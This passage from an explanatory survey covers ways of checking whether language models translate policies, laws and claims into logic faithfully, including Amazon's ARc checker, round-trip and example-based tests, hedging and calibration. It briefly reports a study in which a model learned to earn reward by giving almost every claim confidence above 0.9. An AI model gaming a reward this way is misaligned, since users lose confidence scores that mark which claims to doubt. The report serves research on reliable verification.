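Removing the ambiguous items from SynthNL moved the top-ranked method to last of the three. The higher scores are a fairer measure of how well each method translates clear sentences, but a poor guide to performance on real documents, which still contain unclear passages. ConfoNL's entries average 9 words, and the Virginia laws average 273. Four translators (two models at two settings each) produced formulas with the same meaning for 86.7% of the ConfoNL entries but only 25% of the laws.

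The survey by Brunello and colleagues recommends giving models the symbols and their meanings, then accepting only formulas that are logically equivalent to the reference formula. This would make scores comparable between studies, but it would not test the choice of symbols, which was the main obstacle with the driving laws.

### Why a formula that compiles can still be wrong

Proof assistants check types as well as syntax, so they reject a formula that uses a set where a number belongs. Neither check compares the formula with the English sentence, so both formulas for "Every patient on drug D reported a side effect" pass, as do the faulty formulas about the cat, the turtle and the kidneys.

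A translation can also have the right meaning but fail to compile. For the donut problem, Claude 4 correctly multiplied the number of dozens by the price of a dozen, but it called a function that does not exist in Lean 4.

A solver can detect a few errors of meaning if they make the formulas contradictory. For example, it can report that x = x + 1 has no solution. If a formula is wrong but consistent, the solver finds no contradiction, and detecting the mistake requires comparing the formula with the original sentence.

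In their work on explanations, Quan and colleagues measured how often such errors occur by inspecting random samples of 100 translated sets of premises, explanations and conclusions for each model. An earlier system using DeepSeek-V3 on science questions made a quantifier error in 31% of the sets and an implication error in 23%. With GPT-4o on simpler text about photos, the figures were 6% and 3%. The theorem prover could identify inconsistent variables but not quantifier or implication errors.

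Quan and colleagues' system includes a step in which a model checks the quantifiers against common knowledge, to catch formulas such as "all animals are mammals". When they removed this step, quantifier errors became more common, but the number of explanations that passed the proof check hardly changed. On one set of science questions, the pass rate with DeepSeek-V3 even rose from 90% to 93%.

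## Testing a translation when no correct answer is available

When a chatbot answers a customer, nobody has a correct formula to compare the translation with, so a checker has to rely on indirect signs of a mistake. The simplest sign is disagreement between models. If several models translate the same text into formulas that differ in meaning, at least one formula is probably wrong. Amazon uses this idea in its commercial checker, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which Bayless and colleagues describe and test.

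### How ARc checks an answer

ARc first turns a company's policy document into rules, once per document. It splits the text into passages, and a language model translates each passage into variables and rules. If a formula is malformed, the model receives the error message and tries again. ARc then combines the passages and merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. The result is a list of rules and a fixed vocabulary of variables, each with an English description. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

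The rules describe a single case, such as one customer's request, using numbers, yes-or-no values and lists of options. They contain no quantifiers, so a model can't confuse "every" with "some", but it can still drop a condition or reverse an "if".

Experts at the company can then correct the rules. Software warns them about contradictory rules and unused variables. It also restates the rules in English using fixed templates instead of a language model, whose paraphrase could hide an error. A solver can generate example situations along with the verdicts the rules give, and the experts mark any verdict that looks wrong.

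When the chatbot answers a question, several models each translate the exchange into *premise-conclusion pairs*. For "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", the premise P is that the visitor has at least $50, and the conclusion C is that they can enter. With k translations, the confidence in a pair is

confidence(P, C) = (number of translations that entail P → C but not ¬P) / k.

A solver tests the entailment, so two translations can look different and still agree. A translation that rules out the premise would make "if P, then C" hold for any C, so the condition about ¬P excludes such translations.

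ARc returns one of seven findings for each pair or piece of text:

| Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NoTranslations | The models could not express the text in the vocabulary of the rules |
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few translations agree (by default, all of them must) |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |
| Invalid | The conclusion must be false |
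| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false |
| Valid | The conclusion must be true |

Only Valid counts as approval. The other findings often come with useful detail. For an ambiguous translation, ARc shows two competing versions and a situation in which they differ. For a Satisfiable finding, it gives one situation in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false.

### The park example

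Bayless and colleagues demonstrate ARc on an invented park policy. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission fee with credits, which are worth $1 each but cost $0.60 and come in packs of five. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

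A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot answers that it is not. The answer is correct for a visitor who pays only in cash, but not for one who buys 15 credits:

| | Cash only | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| After the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cash paid toward admission | $32.50 | $23.125 |
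| Cost of the credits | $0 | $9.00 |
| Tax | $3.25 | $3.2125 |
| Total | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

ARc returned Satisfiable and gave both cases. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 judged the answer directly, and both approved it. They considered credits but dismissed them because the smaller discount raises the admission fee. Neither worked out that buying credits more than makes up for the higher fee.

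The result depends on how the rules interpret the policy. If the tax applies to the $38.125 admission fee instead of the visitor's spending, the total with credits is about $35.94, and the chatbot was right. ARc's rules apply the tax to spending, and the solver checks every translation of the answer against them. Agreement between the translators is therefore not evidence that the rules are correct.

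### What 99% soundness means

In logic, a sound method never proves something that does not follow. Bayless and colleagues use the word for a rate:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all samples).

The evaluation used ConditionalQA-logic, a set of 522 question-answer pairs about policy documents. Of these, 349 were valid. Most of the others were made by altering correct answers, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing the answer. The results cover 1,566 decisions, or three per pair, and no human corrected the rules.

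The *false-positive rate* is the share of not-valid answers that the checker approves. Precision here is the share of approved answers that are valid, and recall is the share of valid answers that the checker approves.

| Method | Soundness | False-positive rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 99.2% | 2.5% | 92.6% | 15.6% |
| ARc, at least two of three agree | 98.7% | 4.0% | 91.0% | 20.3% |
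| ARc, one translation | 98.6% | 4.2% | 93.8% | 31.7% |
| Language model judges, all three agree | 98.3% | 5.0% | 92.1% | 29.0% |
| The same judges, given ARc's rules instead of the document | 98.9% | 3.5% | 93.5% | 24.7% |
| RefChecker | 84.4% | 47.2% | 78.9% | 87.6% |

A checker that rejected everything would score 100% on soundness, because it would never approve a wrong answer. ARc's high score partly reflects how few answers it approves. With full agreement, it approved 176 of the 1,566 answers, and 13 of those (about 7%) were wrong. A user who sees the word "Valid" would probably want to know the precision, the share of approved answers that are correct, which was about 93%.

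Requiring full agreement reduced wrong approvals from 22 to 13, but it also reduced correct approvals from 332 to 163, so approved answers were no more reliable than with a single translation.

When language models judged the answers using ARc's rules, they did slightly better on all four measures than ARc did with two-thirds agreement, so it is unclear how much the solver contributes. Some of ARc's advantage over ordinary judges may come from having a clear set of rules.

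Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. It equals 1 − n·f, where n is the share of answers that are not valid and f is the false-positive rate. In this test, n was about a third. The table shows what the results would be for other values of n if ARc's false-positive rate and recall stayed the same.

| Answers that are not valid | Soundness | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
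| 33% (the test) | 99.2% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| 100% | 97.5% | 0% |

ARc would therefore miss its 99% target with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, even if the checker performed no worse. If the chatbot were usually right, a Valid finding would be much more reliable than in the test. The rates might also change, since a real chatbot's mistakes may be harder to spot than a reversed answer.

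Bayless and colleagues accept the low recall because they consider a wrong approval much more harmful than a wrong rejection in regulated industries. A company can send a rejected answer to an employee, or have a model revise it using the solver's feedback, which increased the share of approved answers in their experiments. Requiring full agreement between translations instead of relying on one avoided 9 wrong approvals and lost 169 correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does more than about 19 times as much harm as a needless rejection. That could easily be true of medical advice, but it might not be true of a small refund, especially if employees have to review almost nine answers in ten.

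### Correcting the rules by hand

Real policies are often longer and less orderly than those in ConditionalQA-logic. Bayless and colleagues used Ryanair's refund policy to test the effect of human corrections. They compared ARc's original rules with a version they had spent several hours revising.

One problem was an exception that appeared far from its general rule. The policy first states that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. It later grants refunds in special circumstances, such as when the airline denies boarding. ARc had translated both rules without connecting them. When given a correct answer that a passenger denied boarding could get a refund, ARc returned Impossible and listed the two conflicting rules.

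Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether passengers who took the flight anyway can claim it. Comparing translations might reveal this ambiguity, but only the airline can resolve it.

| | Original rules | Corrected rules |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers approved | 11 of 44 | 20 of 44 |
| Not-valid answers approved | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
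| Soundness | 96.8% | 100% |

The improvement in recall is encouraging because the corrections did not replace wrong approvals with wrong rejections. But the 100% is based on only 18 not-valid answers, and even with no errors among them, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 15%. The test was also easier for the corrected rules because about two-thirds of the test cases had been used in the revision.

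### Why translators can agree and still be wrong

If three translators each made mistakes 10% of the time, independently of one another, all three would be wrong only 0.1% of the time and would rarely make the same mistake. But in the ConditionalQA-logic test, 13 of the 22 wrong approvals remained. Something other than independent translation errors must have caused many of them.

Checking whether the models agree is good at catching one model's occasional mistake, but not a mistake that most models would make. The models share the same rules and vocabulary, so if the vocabulary has no symbol for an irregular heartbeat, all three may choose HeartDisease as the closest match. They may also share training data and habits of interpretation, which can lead them all to misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

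Choosing the most common of several translations can add little accuracy. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) had a small model write ten translations of each text and used a solver to group those with the same meaning. After training, a randomly chosen translation matched the reference 24.1% of the time, and one from the largest group matched it 25.9% of the time. At least one of the ten was correct for only 31.5% of the texts, so voting could not have found a correct translation for the rest. Leading models translate much better than this one, but voting has the same limit whenever all their candidates are wrong.

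Correct translations can also disagree, for example when two models make different but reasonable decisions about what counts as a premise. Such disagreement probably explains part of the drop in ARc's recall when it requires full agreement.

### Round-trip translation

A *round trip* tests a formula by translating it back into English. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use four steps:

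1. A model translates the original text into a formula.
2. In a separate call, the model sees only the formula and describes it in English.
3. In another call, the model translates that description into a second formula.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

If they are not, a model looks for the first step that went wrong and redoes the work from there, up to three times. Amrollahi and colleagues tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law.

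| Rules | Model | Equivalent at first | Equivalent after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 was poor at locating the errors and usually attributed them to the first step. When Claude took over only that task, the share of equivalent pairs after repairs rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

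The round trip is good at exposing unstable translations. The rules that no repair could fix often had exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depended on something else. Others needed a concept missing from the vocabulary, and the two translation steps replaced it with different symbols.

But the solver never compares either formula with the original text. For example, the leaflet allows drug D for patients with neither heart disease nor kidney disease. If the first translation omits kidney disease, an accurate description of the formula is "Patients without heart disease can take this drug safely." Translating this sentence gives the same formula, so the check passes despite the omission. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

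They therefore also used an NLI model to compare each original rule with its English description. The model labeled about 16% of the rules that passed the solver's check as unrelated to the original or contradicting it. Under the full repair method, it gave those labels to rules that failed the check 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as to rules that passed. This suggests the check is informative, but the NLI model was trained on MultiNLI and may rely on word overlap. It could miss an omission like the one in the leaflet example, because the shortened sentence repeats the words of the original.

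One of the researchers also read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 fully matched the original rule, compared with 8 of the 11 that failed. The other four each had only a minor detail wrong. With so few formulas, the difference could be due to chance, but the sample does show that a formula can fail the round trip and still be correct, because the mistake may have happened in translating it back.

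### Testing with concrete examples

People often check an abstract rule by trying it on a specific case. Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025), in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, do this automatically, in a method they call *semantic self-verification*. One of their test problems is about technicians who repair radios, televisions and VCRs. A condition states that Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs, which a faithful formula expresses as

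∀m ¬(Repairs(Stacy, m) ∧ Repairs(Yolanda, m)).

A model might write ∃m instead of ∀m. The formula would then require only that there is at least one type of machine they do not both repair.

To catch this, a model writes one example that fits the condition and one that violates it. In the first, Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions. In the second, both repair televisions. The solver should find the first example consistent with the formula and the second inconsistent. With ∃m, it finds the second consistent too, since Stacy and Yolanda might not both repair radios. The second example therefore fails the test, and a model uses it to correct the formula.

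Raza and Milic-Frayling tested the method on five sets of multiple-choice logic questions, and GPT-4 wrote the formulas and examples. *Verified* means every condition passed its tests.

| Questions | Share verified | Verified answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Law school admission test | 21.7% | 94.0% |
| FOLIO | 25.0% | 98.0% |
| LogicalDeduction | 43.7% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 66.0% | 100% |
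| ProofWriter | 75.2% | 98.7% |

Every verified answer was correct once errors in the answer keys were fixed. For the law school questions, the corrections were confirmed against the original exam. Only about 50 answers to those questions were verified, so their true error rate could still be as high as 6%. The scores apply only to the final multiple-choice answers, which can be right even if a formula is wrong.

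Some wrong formulas from the weaker GPT-3.5 passed the test. In one case, the model used a single symbol for "nice" and "kind", and neither example described someone who was nice but not kind. In another, it translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the formula and the example. Two other mistakes came from conditions the model had added to the problem.

The method can also miss a dropped condition. For the leaflet on drug D, the obvious example that fits the rule is a patient with neither disease who can take the drug safely. The obvious violation is a patient with neither disease who cannot. The faulty formula, which mentions only heart disease, passes both tests. To expose the error, the model would need to generate an example that the leaflet allows but the formula rules out, such as a patient with kidney disease but no heart disease for whom the drug is unsafe. If the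 translation omits an entire sentence, no example tests that sentence, because the method takes its list of conditions from the translation.

### Choosing the safer translation

Two translations may differ because one is stricter. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) use a solver to arrange translations in an *entailment graph*, in which each stricter formula points to the looser ones it entails. They choose a formula based on how it will be used. A formula that a company will enforce should be at least as strict as the original statement, so that it allows nothing the statement forbids. A formula that other people will rely on as an assumption should guarantee no more than the statement does.

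One test of this approach used safety rules for Amazon's cloud services. One rule requires logging for every method in a "stage", which is roughly one deployed version of a web interface. A model wrote ten translations of the rule, which fell into four groups. The largest group, of four, required logging only if the stage had any methods. A group of three also required the stage to have at least one method. These two groups differ only on a stage without methods, which the intended rule treats as a violation. A vote among the translations would therefore choose a formula that misses this violation.

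To find a formula that is safe to enforce, the search starts with the strictest translation, u, and considers a looser one, v. The solver finds the situations that v allows but u does not (v ∧ ¬u), and a language model judges whether the original statement allows all of them. If it does, the search moves on to v. Otherwise, it stays at u. A violation can get through only if the model wrongly answers yes, since a wrong no leaves the formula stricter than necessary.

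Acar and Goldweber collected 64 rules. For 44, all the translations had the same meaning. They had an expert assess the choices for the other 20:

| Method | Matched the expert's choice | Too strict but safe | Unsafe | No formula chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model picks the most consistent translation | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
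| Language model judges each translation separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The method in the last row used the same model and the same kind of question as the entailment graph, but did not compare neighboring formulas. Its poor result suggests that a model is better at judging a specific difference between two formulas than at judging one formula as a whole.

The method still has trouble with errors that all the translations share, because the software assumes that the strictest translation is strict enough. In a larger test with 152 statements, Acar and Goldweber found ten for which no translation was strict enough, and three more for which the model wrongly accepted a looser formula. They count the ten as cases where the method should abstain, but the software did not detect them. If the ten count as errors, there were at least 13 in total, or about 9%. There may have been more, because people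 inspected only the choices that Claude Opus 4.6 had flagged as suspicious, and the same model had written the translations and judged the differences between them.

A checker like ARc could apply the same idea to each part of an argument. The formal rules and premises should be no stronger than the English ones, and the formal conclusion should be no weaker. Any proof of the formal conclusion would then also hold for the original argument. Dropping kidney disease when translating the leaflet breaks this principle, because the shortened rule implies safety for more patients than the leaflet does.

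### Numerical and vacuity checks

Some checks can find errors without a language model. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) combines two such checks with language model judges to test mathematical statements in Lean. The numerical check picks sample values and calculates whether the statement holds for them. The vacuity check looks for statements that are true for an uninteresting reason. For instance, it replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one. If the proof still works, the theorem's assumptions probably contradict each other.

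The vacuity check caught an error in a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral. The original text ordered the zeros by absolute value, but the Lean version ordered them by real part. No sequence can satisfy both that condition and the theorem's other assumptions. Lean accepted the proof, and all the language model judges accepted the translation.

The numerical check caught a different kind of problem, a false statement that had been translated correctly into Lean. The statement came from an existing dataset and gave a bound for a sum. For the function eᶻ, it requires |z| ≤ C|z|² for some fixed number C, which fails as z approaches zero. None of the other methods in the comparison flagged it.

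Mei and Douglas compared their full method with a single judgment by GPT-5.5 on three datasets. One of these, FLMF, is their own collection of statements about special functions, and the other two cover university mathematics.

| Dataset | Accepted statements that were wrong: full method | Accepted statements that were wrong: GPT-5.5 | Correct statements flagged: full method | Correct statements flagged: GPT-5.5 |
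|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLMF | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Beyond Compilation | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| ProofNet | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The full method accepted fewer wrong statements but flagged more correct ones, much like ARc with full agreement. Some of the statements counted as correct turned out to have errors. The full method also compares the original text with an English description of the Lean statement, so the improvement does not come only from the mechanical checks.

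Each mechanical check catches only some errors. The numerical check works only on statements that software can evaluate. It can miss an error that affects only a few isolated points, and it can't detect a translation that is true but covers fewer cases than the original. The test for contradictory assumptions needs a finished proof.

A more basic problem with using the numerical check on chatbot answers is that it tests whether a translation is true instead of whether it is faithful. A faithful translation of a false claim is also false, so a failed check could help find the chatbot's error but would not show that the translator had made one. The vacuity check is easier to adapt. ARc already looks for contradictory rules and warns users when a premise or conclusion is true or false regardless of the rules.

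### Training a model to recognize wrong translations

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, trained a model to recognize wrong translations directly. They focused on formulas that give the same solver verdict as a reference formula but differ in meaning. They created training examples by having a solver compare translations with references and by changing details in correct formulas, such as turning > into <. The trained model receives only the original text and a translation, and its score is the probability it assigns to the answer "Yes, this is correct."

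They report how often each method would give a correct translation a higher score than a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | 950 translations | Separate set of 488 |
|---|---|---|
| Solver verdict alone | 0.500 | |
| Agreement among five attempts | 0.863 | |
| Round-trip translation | | 0.578 |
| Trained model | 0.961 | 0.950 |

Agreement between translations is a useful signal, though it misses errors they share. The round-trip test did only slightly better than guessing, perhaps because it tends to reproduce the first translation's mistakes.

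The trained model's score measures agreement with the reference formulas, which may not match how readers understand the text. Singh and colleagues compared the trained model with an ordinary language model judge on a set of disputed translations. The trained model was much better at predicting which translations matched the reference (0.907 against 0.654), but worse at predicting which ones a panel of language models considered faithful to the text (0.679 against 0.778). It had apparently learned some of the interpretations used in the references for ambiguous sentences, so a company whose customers read those sentences differently would get the wrong verdict with high confidence.

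## Hedges, probabilities and reported speech

None of these tests can recover a word that the extractor dropped before the translation began. *Hedges*, which are words or phrases that weaken a speaker's commitment, such as "may" or "suggests", are easy to drop. Sentence (1) of the answer about drug D, "Two trials suggest that drug D may lower blood pressure", has two hedges, and both are missing from claim (a), "Drug D lowers blood pressure".

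### Four ways to treat a hedge

An extractor can do four things with a hedged statement. The table shows the verdict a well-informed verifier would reach in each case.

| Treatment | Resulting claim | If the drug works | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the hedge | Drug D lowers blood pressure | True | False |
| Keep the hedge | Drug D may lower blood pressure | True | Usually still true |
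| Discard the sentence | None | No verdict | No verdict |
| Turn the hedge into a probability | There is a 60% chance that drug D lowers blood pressure | Small penalty | Larger penalty |

Dropping the hedge allows a clear verdict, but the checker is then judging a stronger claim than the answer made. If the drug does not work, a cautious answer scores as badly as a confident one. In a rule checker, the solver would also treat the drug's benefit as an established premise and derive advice from it.

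Keeping "may" is faithful but leaves little to check. On the usual reading, the claim means only that the available evidence leaves the question open, so it stays true until someone rules the effect out. Ordinary first-order logic also has no operator for "may", so a translator would probably invent a label such as MayLowerPressure, and the solver couldn't apply any rule about drugs that lower blood pressure to it.

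Discarding the sentence avoids both problems but leaves the drug's main benefit unchecked. Turning the hedge into a probability keeps the uncertainty and still lets the outcome count for or against the answer. But "may" doesn't specify a number, so somebody has to choose one, and the 60% here is invented. A single outcome also can't prove a probability right or wrong.

### What a hedge applies to

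"May", "trials suggest" and "I think" all weaken a statement, but different facts make each one true:

- "Drug D may lower blood pressure" hedges the content. It is true if the evidence leaves the effect open.
- "Two trials suggest that drug D lowers blood pressure" attributes the content to a source. It is true if two trials exist and their results point that way, even if the drug turns out not to work.
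- "I think drug D lowers blood pressure" hedges the speaker's confidence. It is true if the speaker thinks so, whatever the trials found.

Sentence (1) combines the first two. An extractor that returns "Drug D may lower blood pressure" omits the trials as the source, while one that returns "Two trials suggest that drug D lowers blood pressure" makes their findings sound firmer than the answer did.

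Attribution raises the questions of whether the source reported the finding and whether the finding is correct. A checker that tests only whether the source reported it will approve "One website reports that drug D cures diabetes" as long as such a website exists, while a checker that tests only the finding will reject an accurate report of a mistaken study. An extractor could return both claims and label one as the report and the other as its content, so that the user could see when an answer represented its source correctly but the source was wrong.

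The word used to report a view matters too. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's tests, a text mentioned "Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed", and the model listed "Light always travels at a constant speed" as a separate piece of information. Metropolitansky and Larson counted this as an error because it turned one person's view into a general statement. That seems strict, since a writer who uses "recognition" normally accepts the fact too. The objection would be much stronger if the text had said "Einstein's belief".

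Researchers studied these distinctions well before current language models. In the CoNLL-2010 shared task, a competition for language-processing systems, teams had to find uncertain sentences in biology papers and Wikipedia articles and, for the biology papers, mark which words each hedge governs. An extractor must do this too. In "Drug D may lower blood pressure and costs $5 a month", "may" does not apply to the price. For the CommitmentBank, a dataset from 2019, people rated on a scale how strongly a speaker is committed to a clause that follows a verb such as "think" or "know". The verbs appear in contexts such as questions and negated sentences.

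### What extractors do with hedged sentences

Current extractors have different instructions for hedges. Claimify rejects speculation about what "could" happen but keeps a sentence that begins "Some economists anticipate", presumably because a reader can check what economists anticipate. It might keep sentence (1) as a report about two trials or reject it because of "may".

The prompt in *VERISCORE* excludes hypotheticals, such as statements with "would be", and keeps quotations with their source. One worked example contains a quotation from the basketball player Kevin Garnett, followed by speculation that NBA history might have been different. The answer given for it includes only the quotation.

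The TriQua prompt from Liu and colleagues has the model keep words like "may" and "can" inside the claim. If the text reports what someone said, found or estimated, the report becomes the main fact. Sentence (1) would probably become a triple of "two trials", "suggest" and "drug D may lower blood pressure", which preserves both hedges. But the prompt also excludes predictions and speculation, so the model must decide which uses of "may" are speculative. The worked examples keep "potentially carcinogenic" as a description of a chemical and return nothing for a passage that contains "In my opinion" and "I suspect".

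Medical records need a different approach, because a suspected diagnosis can matter as much as a confirmed one. *VeriFact* (2025), which checks clinical text against a patient's records, therefore accepts a hypothesis in the text as a claim.

The tests of these extractors do not count lost hedges separately. Metropolitansky and Larson found that the most common causes of claims that did not follow from the text were outside knowledge and invalid inferences, so lost hedges may be a smaller problem in the claims that extractors return. This finding does not cover hedged sentences that an extractor skips.

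People also find hedges hard to judge. Three annotators for *VERISCORE* compared claims with search results and did not all agree on 9 of 50. One source of disagreement was a claim with "can" where the evidence had "could". In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two raters classified how much uncertainty models' answers expressed. Their agreement was 0.50 at first, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 1 after they reread the definitions and scored the answers again, so precise definitions seem to help a lot.

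### Whether models hedge when they are unsure

Preserving a hedge is more useful if the hedge reflects real doubt. Sadi and colleagues gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest.

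Across both versions, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. Hedges carried some information, but 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedges. (The raters did not count "likely" or "generally" as hedges.) If you picked one wrong and one right answer at random and guessed that the more hedged one was wrong, you would be right about 56% of the time, counting ties as half. This measure is called *AUROC*, and chance is 50%. The models were told to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and half of the questions were deliberately incomplete, so the exact rates may not apply to ordinary chatbot use.

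A model could still use hedges consistently in its own way, with "perhaps" always indicating the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, then sampled more answers to each question. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of these other answers that did not contradict it. For each hedge, they averaged this confidence over the sentences that used it, then checked how well the average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

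The average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 across models on the same dataset, and from 0.12 to 0.29 on a different one. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. An extractor that always converted "probably" to 70% would therefore misstate the confidence of many models on many tasks.

The ranking of the hedges was more stable, though partly because Liu and Cohan included "no hedge" as a category. For the model Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings on different datasets was 0.88 with that category and 0.27 without it.

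*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead has several language models rate how confident a statement sounds by comparing it with phrases that people have already rated. The ratings estimate the confidence a reader would perceive, which helps predict whether an answer will mislead someone. This can differ from the answering model's own confidence, and neither number is the probability that the drug works.

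### How judges react to hedges

If the verifier is a language model, a hedge can change its verdict even when the facts are the same. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers and having models grade them against a reference answer. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers without these phrases and only 47.8% with them. Its rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 46.8% to 87.2%, but mostly because it became much more likely to reject any answer, right or wrong.

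The larger Llama-3-70B was much less sensitive, and its acceptance of correct answers fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges did not show the bias. The effect shrank with model size, and all the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may judge better.

A claim checker should recognize that "Drug D may lower blood pressure" and "Drug D lowers blood pressure" need different evidence. If it treats them alike, it has in effect dropped the hedge. It also should not take the hedge as a sign that the answer is wrong.

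Benchmark grading can also discourage hedging. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews ten influential evaluations for binary grading, which rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing.

### A number for each claim

Instead of interpreting hedges, a system can attach a numerical confidence to each claim. One way to get the number is to sample several answers to the same question. For a claim s and m sampled answers y₁, …, yₘ, one of the methods Bouchard and colleagues compared is

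confidence(s) = (1/m) · Σ P(yⱼ entails s),

where an NLI model estimates each probability. They found that this simple score did as well as or better than more complex ones. It measures how consistently the model repeats a claim, so a misconception that appears in every answer will get a high score.

Another way is to train the model to state its confidence. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters list its claims and give each a confidence from 0 to 1. VeriScore's verifier checked the claims, and another model corrected the numbers to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. The Llama model then trained on pairs of outputs that differed only in the confidence given to the same claims, so it could learn which numbers were better. A separate stage rewarded correct claims.

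When Liu and Wang rewarded correct claims and accurate confidence together, about 95% of the model's confidence scores ended up above 0.9. As more claims became correct, the model could easily earn the reward by reporting high confidence, even though the scores no longer helped to identify the wrong claims.

With the separate stages, the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. The confidence scores became better at separating correct claims from incorrect ones on FactBench, a set of varied questions, where AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.67. On biographies, AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.68. The finished system can remove claims below a chosen confidence and print the confidence score next to each remaining claim.

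These numbers depend on the verifier used in training. If VeriScore's search tends to miss evidence for some kind of true claim, the model will learn low confidence in such claims. Numbers also do not remove the need for careful extraction. A system might be 95% confident that two trials suggest a benefit and 60% confident that the drug works. If the extractor drops "two trials suggest" and keeps the 95%, the result is 95% confidence in the benefit itself, which is worse than the original hedge.

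### What calibration can measure

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the claims it gives a confidence of 0.7, about 70% should be true. Two common scores measure this:

- *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups claims by confidence. It takes the gap between average confidence and the share of true claims in each group, then averages the gaps, weighted by group size.
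- The *Brier score* is the average of (p − z)², where p is the confidence in a claim and z is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

Lower scores are better on both measures. Liu and Wang point out that a model can score well on both by giving every claim a confidence equal to the average accuracy. Suppose that 70 of 100 claims are true. Model A gives every claim a confidence of 0.7. Model B gives a confidence of 1.0 to 60 claims, of which 54 are true, and 0.8 to the other 40, of which 16 are true.

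| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.79 |

Model A has the better score on both calibration measures, but its confidence scores don't help in deciding which claims to check. Model B is overconfident, but its lower-confidence group contains 24 of the 30 false claims. Liu and Wang therefore put more weight on AUROC. AUROC alone isn't enough either, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A model that gave every false claim a confidence of 0.98 and every true claim 0.99 would have a perfect AUROC.

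Calibration is a property of a group of claims, so it cannot settle whether a particular claim is true. If the system assigns a probability of 0.7 to the claim that drug D lowers blood pressure and the drug turns out not to work, that probability may still have been reasonable, since about three in ten such claims should be false. Testing calibration takes many examples, because even with 100 claims at 0.7, chance alone can move the share of true claims by about nine percentage points in either direction.

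The measured accuracy also depends on how claims are grouped. A model might be right about 70% of the time across all the claims to which it assigns a probability of 0.7, but only 50% of the time across those about clinical trials. The claim about drug D belongs to both groups. The narrower group is usually more relevant, but it has fewer examples from which to estimate the rate.

A solver adds another difficulty because it treats each premise as simply true. If a valid proof uses premises with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and the rules themselves are certain, the conclusion has a probability of at least

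1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ),

or zero if this is negative. With three premises at 0.9 each, the conclusion is at least 70% likely. With ten, the guaranteed minimum is zero. If the ten premises are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 35%. A checker could report such a figure next to its verdict, so that "valid" would not hide the doubts about the premises. The figure would be only as reliable as the confidence in each premise.

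## Implied meaning, presupposition and omission

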